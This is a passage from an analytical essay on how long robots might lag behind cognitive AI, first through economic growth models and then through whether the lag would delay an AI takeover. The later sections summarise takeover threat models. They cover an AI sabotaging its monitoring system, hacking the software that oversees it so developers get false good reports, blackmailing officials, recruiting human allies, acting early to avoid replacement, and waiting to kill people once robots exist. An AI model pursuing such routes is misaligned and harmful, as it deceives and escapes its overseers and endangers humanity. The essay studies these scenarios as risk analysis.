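*GATE* represents a manufacturing delay only indirectly, by making expansion more expensive the faster it happens. Its formula implies that if an economy spent the full value of its existing capital stock on new capital in one year, about 73% of that spending would become usable capital. The documentation gives the share lost as around 70%, which seems to confuse it with the share kept. In the model, doubling the capital stock in a year would be expensive, but a planner with enough money could do it. The robot industry's dependence on a few kinds of precision gear suggests that such fast expansion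 would be harder than the model assumes.

### A burst of automation with a long tail

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by the computing they need. One of their examples of a demanding task is walking on two legs over uneven ground, so some physical work would presumably be automated late. But they define AGI as AI that can do everything people can, including physical tasks, so their scenarios have no lag between AGI and capable robots. In their two AGI scenarios, machines can do every task after five or 20 years, and output then grows by 18% a year, doubling about every four years.

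Another of their scenarios is closer to a robotics lag. AI quickly takes over a large share of tasks, for instance because it automates cognitive jobs, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 (ρ = −1). Wages collapse early on, when there are suddenly more workers than the remaining tasks require. Wages start to grow again from about year nine, because investment has made machines plentiful relative to workers.

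In the early years of that scenario, a lag might not slow growth at all. According to Korinek and Suh, automating more tasks raises output only while there are enough machines to do them. If the existing machines can do as much work as the existing people, the gains stop once half of all tasks are automated, because the economy then has enough people for the remaining tasks but is short of machines. If machines can do ten times as much work as people, the gains continue until ten-elevenths of tasks are automated. Once the gains have stopped, a technique for automating physical work would add nothing to output until investment had provided enough additional machines.

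However, this result assumes that a machine costs the same whichever task it does and that people can move freely between tasks. Running another copy of an AI is much cheaper than building a robot, so cognitive work would probably become abundant almost immediately, and physical work would become the bottleneck sooner than in the simulation.

The same paper describes something like a deployment lag. When machines suddenly become able to do a large group of tasks, companies don't yet own the specialised equipment, so people keep doing the work at first. Companies then invest in the equipment, and wages fall until it has replaced everyone in those tasks. Korinek and Suh use computing hardware as their example, but robots would fit equally well. They don't estimate how long the replacement would take with robots, and they expect recent progress in robotics to affect manual jobs in much the same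 way that cognitive jobs are affected.

### If AI automated only remote work

In a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett estimated what would happen if AI automated remote work and robots did not improve, which is in effect an endless robotics lag. He used the production function above, with remote and in-person work in place of C and P.

Barnett used a language model to classify the tasks in the O*NET database, and 34% were classed as remote. He assumed that AI would increase remote work 100- to 1,000-fold and that half of the people it displaced would move into in-person tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between remote and in-person work is 0.5, American output roughly doubles. Unlimited remote work alone would multiply output by 1 ÷ 0.66, or about 1.5. The displaced workers who moved would increase in-person work by about a quarter, bringing output to 1.9 times its original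 level.

With an elasticity of 10, the formula gives a roughly 300-fold increase in output for a 1,000-fold increase in remote work. Barnett considers a high elasticity more likely and thinks a tenfold expansion is probable.

Barnett's main evidence comes from the Covid-19 pandemic, when roughly a third of American workers began working remotely but output fell by only about 9%. This is weak support for such a high elasticity. People moved the tasks that were easiest to do from home, while builders and nurses kept working in person and government spending supported the economy. The pandemic showed that much office work can be done from home, but not that more of it can replace physical work such as bricklaying. Barnett accepts that remote tasks may be more common than his 34% figure suggests, but argues that automating them would then still have a very large effect.

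Barnett also cites research on how easily skilled workers can replace unskilled ones, which may imply an elasticity of about 4. But surgeons are highly skilled and work with their hands, so education is a poor guide to whether a job can be done remotely. Any elasticity measured from small changes might also fall after a 1,000-fold increase, because companies would replace the easiest in-person tasks first. His twofold increase is therefore better supported than his tenfold one.

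### An 81-year lag from computing costs

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, gives an explicit lag between cognitive and physical automation. He adapts a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which computers can eventually do all essential work, by making physical tasks need far more computing. In his numerical example, replacing an hour of cognitive work takes 10^14 computer operations and replacing an hour of physical work takes 10^21, ten million times as many. The available computing grows by about 22% a year, a continuous rate of 0.2. There is enough to automate all cognitive work after 11.5 years and all physical work after about 92:

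Lag = ln(10,000,000) ÷ 0.2 ≈ 81 years

The lag depends entirely on the cost gap and the growth rate, both of which are rough guesses. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the number of AIs the world could run at a given level of ability is growing about 25-fold a year, because computing capacity is expanding and models are becoming more efficient. At that rate, a ten-million-fold gap would close in five years.

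The gap may also be too wide. The consumer graphics card that runs the MIT robot model described earlier can perform very roughly 10^18 operations an hour, about a thousandth of Bara's figure for physical work. The MIT model is still unreliable, but better control would have to take about a thousand times as much computing to justify 10^21. Bara's model also assumes that machines can do physical work as soon as there is enough computing, without anyone having to build robots or factories.

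Output still grows quickly in Bara's model, despite the 81-year lag. He gives cognitive and physical work equal weight and sets ρ at zero, so output has no ceiling. By his growth formula, the increase in computing alone would raise output by about 10% a year, doubling it every seven years, while people still did all the physical work. With a negative ρ, output could easily grow more slowly until robots arrived, even if the lag were much shorter.

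### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume an elasticity below 1, so a shortage of any essential task, which they call a "weak link", limits total output. To measure how much weak links mattered in the past, they used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks American businesses had automated since 1950. If machines had kept improving but taken over no new tasks after 1950, productivity would have grown 87% less by 2023.

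During the robotics lag, AI that kept improving but could do only cognitive tasks would fairly closely resemble machines confined to the tasks they did in 1950. But the evidence is weaker than the precise figure suggests, and Jones and Tonetti call their own use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement".

They forecast that growth will reach only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, they forecast explosive growth, but not until around 2060. Their paper is preliminary, and the figures have changed between versions. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites an earlier draft, which put the gain in output by 2040 at only 4% and suggested that any explosion in growth might not come until after 2100.

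The model doesn't separate physical tasks from cognitive ones. In the model, the tasks at which people are least productive tend to be automated first. Jones and Tonetti connected this assumption with Moravec's paradox in a January 2026 presentation. Seeing and handling objects, which people do well, might therefore be automated late. The assumption implies an order of automation but no date for robots.

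The slower forecast assumes that automation will continue at roughly its historical pace, so it is not evidence that the robotics lag will be long. If robots could do most physical work a few years after cognitive AGI, that assumption would be wrong. Bayesian Investor (2026), a blog whose writer heard Jones speak about the research, makes a similar objection. In the fastest scenario the blog discusses, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30%, mainly because they think automation will happen earlier than Jones allows.

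### How far people could ease the bottleneck

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over "the vast majority" of weak links. How far this holds depends largely on what displaced workers do. The table shows the highest possible output, as a multiple of today's, when machines do unlimited amounts of some tasks and people do the rest. It assumes ρ = −1 and equal weight for each task.

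| Share of tasks that people still do | People stay in their present tasks | Everyone moves to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 times | 4 times |
| A quarter | 4 times | 16 times |
| A tenth | 10 times | 100 times |

The largest gains come near the end of automation, as Jones says. But if people can move to the tasks that haven't been automated, output could grow up to 16-fold while they still do a quarter of all tasks. With Davidson's ρ of −0.5, the limit would be 64-fold.

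Real workers would fall between the two columns. Moving takes time, so it would ease the bottleneck more during a ten-year lag than a one-year lag, though the shorter lag would limit growth only briefly.

Human workers would also help to end the lag. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, people would have to help build the first advanced general-purpose robots, so industrial growth would begin fairly gradually, although AI could speed it up by directing their work. Models with a fixed order of automation leave out this effort to build robots. A shortage of physical labor would increase the reward for building them, and some of the extra output from cognitive AI could pay for them.

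The forecasts differ partly because they cover different things. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts growth in physical industry, such as manufactured goods, buildings and infrastructure, rather than in gross domestic product (GDP). Jones and Tonetti consider the whole economy, where the scarcest services limit total output. If robots made factory goods very cheap, those goods would make up a smaller share of GDP, and nursing or teaching that people still did would make up a larger one.

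Binder's machine-building economy avoids most of that problem because it includes few such services. Its output of steel, electricity and robots could double every year while GDP grew much more slowly. The end of the robotics lag might therefore show up in industrial statistics several years before it had much effect on GDP.

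## Whether the lag delays an AI takeover

In an AI takeover, AI systems pursuing their own goals take control away from humans. Whether a long robotics lag would offer any protection depends on what counts as a takeover. AI has decisive influence if the people who run governments, armies and large companies almost always follow its advice but could still refuse it. It has disempowered humanity if people could not regain control even after realising they needed to. It is self-sufficient if it can survive without people.

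| Outcome | Does AI need robots for it? |
|---|---|
| Decisive influence | No |
| Disempowering humanity | Not if enough people work and fight on its behalf |
| Surviving without people | Yes, or other machinery that can do the same work |

A long lag would do little to stop AI from gaining influence, but it would delay AI's ability to operate entirely without people. It is harder to say whether the lag would also delay human disempowerment.

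### Influence through politics and software

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, an AI gains control of the American government mainly by being useful. By December 2027, cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to it directly, and nearly all of them do for hours every day. It trades favours between politicians and plays down arguments against its own interests. It breaks the rules, perhaps by blackmailing an official, only when it is extremely sure nobody will find out.

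Kokotajlo and colleagues chose not to make this AI able to persuade anyone of anything, and they say the story would make sense even if it were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. That much political skill would probably not be enough on its own, since typical lobbyists do not end up running governments. But the AI also works in every important office at once and gives better advice than anyone else, and it can do both without a body.

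By this point in *AI 2027*, the AI could plausibly attempt an open coup, but it waits because people could probably still "pull the plug". *AI 2027* describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future, a year before factories are making a million robots a month. However, nothing in the story makes it physically impossible to switch the AI off in early 2028. Officials leave it running because they trust it and because it has sabotaged the system meant to monitor it. Until it has robots, its position depends on people not finding out that it can't be trusted.

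Carl Shulman, a researcher whose earlier work led to Davidson's growth model, explained to Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023) how people might lose control of an AI without noticing. Everything developers use to train, monitor and restrain an AI is software. An AI that hacked the servers it runs on could alter that software, and its developers would keep receiving good reports. It would not have to escape to other computers, because companies would keep supplying it with chips and electricity and would eventually build robots for it. Shulman thinks this loss of software control may be the decisive moment, because people could no longer prevent the later steps.

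His account assumes that the AIs all want to take over and will act together, so none of them warns the developers. He also told Patel that an AI is in an "astonishingly difficult" position before it has hacked the servers, because it has to do good work whenever people might check, even if the work is designing defences against an AI rebellion. In 2023 he put the probability of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day.

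### Using other people's hands

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* makes the best-known case that AI could defeat humanity without bodies. Karnofsky sets aside why AI would attack and considers only whether it could succeed. The AI he imagines is essentially cognitive AGI and need not be smarter than a capable human.

He supposes that training such an AI takes 10^30 computer operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The same amount of computation would run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, so the AI's owner could use the computers that trained it to run roughly 300 million copies for a year. That is equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The number of copies depends heavily on how much computation each one needs. If each needed a hundred times as much, there would be about three million copies, still more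 than the number of people in the American armed forces.

Karnofsky compares these AIs to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. They could earn money by trading or research, and recruit human allies through deception, blackmail or honest promises of better treatment later. He accepts that people could switch off the servers, so the AIs would first need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a place to run servers and factories safe from shutdown. An ally could rent the property in their own name, which would make it hard for the authorities to recognise the danger. Or the AIs could stay on a company's servers and fake evidence that they were doing its work.

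Keeping the number of AIs small might not help. Karnofsky suggests that a single AI that found enough security holes could copy itself to other servers, recruit a few people and rent more computing power. To outsiders, this might look like an ordinary group of traders renting servers.

But most of these routes still end with physical force. The AIs at the headquarters build robots, drones and other military equipment, develop weapons, or take over equipment that already exists. Karnofsky's argument shows that AI might obtain these things with human help, but not that it could take over without them. If capable robots were decades away, the AIs would have to rely more on people and on machines already connected to a network.

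Shulman told Patel that an AI could steal funds and hire people, including criminals, but that nobody builds a national army by stealing tens of billions of dollars. He expects bargaining to matter more. An AI could offer advanced technology to a country that had fallen behind, in return for workers, server farms and robot factories under the AI's control. It could also improve its allies' existing weapons with software that aimed and steered them better, which would need no new robots. Shulman thinks Iraqi losses in the two Iraq wars were about a hundred times as high as American losses, and he attributes much of the American advantage to better-aimed weapons.

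Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to accept such a deal. Shulman replied that each government would worry that another might accept if it refused. He compared the AI to the Spanish conquistadors, who overthrew the Aztec empire with an army made up overwhelmingly of local people who resented Aztec rule. The comparison supports the idea that a small outside force can win by exploiting its opponents' divisions. But the Spaniards could do some of the fighting themselves, and nobody could switch them off.

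### What AI would lose with its workers

An AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity and, more slowly, its chips. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, graphics chips last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. If chips lasted six years and their ages were evenly spread, half of them would have failed after three years without replacements.

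Even with very good robots, an AI would have to learn thousands of specialised jobs to replace human workers. AI Impacts argues that an AI would be reckless to kill everyone before testing whether it could do all these jobs, and that people would notice the tests. It is much easier to see whether an AI is making semiconductors or maintaining its own power grid than whether it is lying about its goals.

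However, AI may not need to hide the tests if companies automate chip production as soon as they can, as Cotra expects. An AI preparing to live without people would then look the same as one doing its job.

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra agrees that AI would have to become self-sufficient before killing everyone, or it would destroy itself. But she thinks AI could plausibly take over the world, and keep firm control of it, while still depending on people for important physical tasks. Her ten-year forecast for self-sufficient AI is therefore not a forecast of when a takeover could happen.

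It is uncertain how long an AI would need people. A reader of the AI Impacts essay objected that it overlooks fairly obvious ways an AI could reduce its difficulties. Shulman described one possibility to Patel, a compact "seed" of flexible machines that could slowly rebuild industry after a catastrophe. The seed could be much less efficient than today's factories, as long as it made more parts than it lost to wear. Shulman concedes that a seed built with current technology would have to be very large, and that a small one would require technology AI has yet to develop. An AI that could build one would not have to wait for hundreds of millions of robots to replace the world's workers.

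Also, the need for workers restrains an AI only if it wants to survive and judges its own abilities correctly. AI Impacts acknowledges that an AI might destroy itself along with humanity, much as some murderers kill themselves as well as their victims. It considers this less likely because an AI with no long-term goals would have less reason to seek power.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, gives a different reason why an AI would have to manage without people to cause human extinction. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), he writes that his team studied whether an AI could do this if it tried, and concluded that it would be extremely hard, though not impossible, because people are numerous, adaptable and widely spread. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the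 species. The AI would therefore have to keep hunting for survivors without human help after society had collapsed. It would also need to have extinction as its goal, control the relevant physical systems, and be able to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that the RAND team set the bar too high, because an AI could take control without first killing everyone. Conquerors seldom kill whole populations. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time. The reply also questions the RAND team's assumption that deliberately spreading a disease would require capable robots, since an AI might hire people to do it.

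One reader answered that this changes the subject, because the RAND team had asked only about extinction. But if an AI could take control first and kill people later, the need for self-sufficiency limits only how soon it could cause extinction, and that date matters less than the date of takeover. Rotterdam is weaker evidence that AI could gain control without robots, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and could plainly destroy more cities. The example shows how few people an attacker may have to kill, but an AI would still need soldiers, weapons or machines to make its threats believable.

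### An AI that waits for robots

Robots would make a takeover much simpler. Forethought notes that many routes to takeover involve AI gaining control of new physical infrastructure, so a faster industrial explosion would, other things being equal, allow AI to overthrow humanity sooner. Shulman described one such route to Patel. If people build a largely automated army without knowing that a hostile AI has corrupted its software, the takeover might begin when the machines disobey an order. Factory robots would pose a similar danger, because AI would be running factories that could make weapons.

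A patient AI could therefore secure its influence first and let people build the robots, as happens in *AI 2027*. During 2028 the AI tells American generals that China is developing terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both governments respond by building robot factories as fast as they can. By late 2029 everybody knows the machines could overpower them, but nothing bad happens, and people's trust grows each week. The AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030. Scott Alexander's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, explains that the AI could act around then because it would have automated enough of the economy to survive without people.

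In this story, the AI's political influence shortens the robotics lag. In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman said that human hands would be the scarcest resource after an explosion in AI's abilities, so billions of people would build the first robots under AI's direction. He calculated that the car industry processes enough material to make a billion human-sized robots a year, and thought that robots could be doing more physical work than people in less than a year. A billion is a hundred times the yearly output that Denain and Rivière considered plausible for 2030. But human workers would lose their importance soon after robots became numerous, however long that took.

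If robots took ten years longer to arrive in *AI 2027*, the AI would still have decisive influence in December 2027, but it could not safely kill everyone until about 2040. It would have to keep its intentions secret for twelve and a half years instead of two and a half. If the chance of exposure were 10% a year, the wait would reduce its chance of remaining undetected from 77% to 27%.

The 10% figure is invented, and the real risk would probably change over time. An AI that ran the monitoring system and advised the investigators might become harder to expose each year. But a long wait has other dangers. Shulman told Patel that some AIs might prefer to act early because their developers would otherwise replace them with newer models. An AI that expected to be replaced within a year could not wait ten years for robots. It would have to act with the people and machines available, or give its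 successor the same goals, as the AI in *AI 2027* does.

A long lag would probably delay the point at which people could no longer regain control, unless AI could rule securely through people. Human dictators rule through others who farm and fight for them, but they sometimes fall when soldiers refuse to shoot. Patel raised a similar objection, that the Taliban and the Vietcong had defeated a far better-equipped American army. Shulman replied that an AI could watch everyone through the cameras and microphones in billions of phones, and would not be held back by the legal and ethical limits that restrained the Americans. Surveillance would help an AI find rebels, but until it had robots, it would still need people willing to arrest them.

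### What people could do with the time

Extra years would help with safety research and with agreeing on rules. Shulman told Patel that people might get valuable research even from AIs they did not trust, because they could check the results of many experiments for themselves. He also thought the concentrated chip supply chain would help governments mainly to regulate AI before a crisis, rather than to disrupt an AI that had already turned hostile.

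Governments could deliberately lengthen the lag by restricting general-purpose robots, but competition would make that difficult. Shulman expects countries that distrust each other to fear that a rival with a robot economy could defeat them, and Forethought thinks that a country leading in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive military advantage. A longer lag also wouldn't help if decision-makers were unwilling to use the extra time. In *AI 2027*, researchers find signs in autumn 2027 that the AI is working against them, but a government and company committee votes six to four to keep using it, partly because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

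People would also have bargaining power, since they could stop work, but almost all of them might have to do so. Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people. If the number is 50 million, that is about 1% of the world's five billion people of working age, so AI might find enough workers even if 99% of people refused to help. It would be harder to find them in the right places, such as the Chilean mine in Lee's example, and those workers would need food, housing and transport from other people.

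This bargaining power would shrink before robots could do every job. Cotra says in her conversation with Lee that once AI needed only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could make a takeover possible. Specialists might lose their power even earlier, because striking engineers would be easier to replace if AI could guide untrained people through skilled jobs, as Shulman expects. Lee hopes workers would refuse to take orders from AI, but they might not know they were working for it. The AIs Karnofsky describes could work through companies that their human allies officially own.

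The most direct protection would be the ability to switch AI off. Shulman thinks AI would be most vulnerable in the earliest stages of a takeover because large server farms are easy to find and need a lot of electricity. He gave Patel the example of an 80-terabyte model. Leading chips at the time had 80 or 160 gigabytes of fast memory, so the model would need at least 500 of them to run and could not run undetected on a gaming computer. It could, however, store a copy on ordinary hard disks, or train smaller models that kept the skills it needed most.

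An AI might also deter people from using the switch. Shulman suggested that if it could credibly threaten to kill most of a country's citizens, the government might hesitate to destroy the AI's servers. The AI could promise to treat people well if they left it alone while it built robots, and they could not know whether it would keep the promise. Patel thought governments would see that giving in meant losing power for good, but Shulman doubted that they would choose certain death over a promise that might be sincere.

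Even without threats, switching AI off would become more disruptive during the lag. Cognitive AGI might be doing most of the remote work in banks, hospitals and power companies, so a shutdown could stop them all at once. People would depend on AI for other work as heavily as AI depended on them for physical work. Companies could limit the damage by keeping enough trained staff to run essential services without AI, though they would have to pay people to do work that AI could do more cheaply.

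Cotra suggests in Planned Obsolescence that an AI attempting a takeover before robots were ready would try to become more self-sufficient, and that people could watch for the signs. Secret server farms or unexplained orders for factory equipment would be good evidence of such an attempt. A patient AI might not build or order anything secretly, because its owners would already be buying the equipment. It would be more useful to check regularly whether people could still run the power stations, chip factories and robots after cutting off the AI's access.
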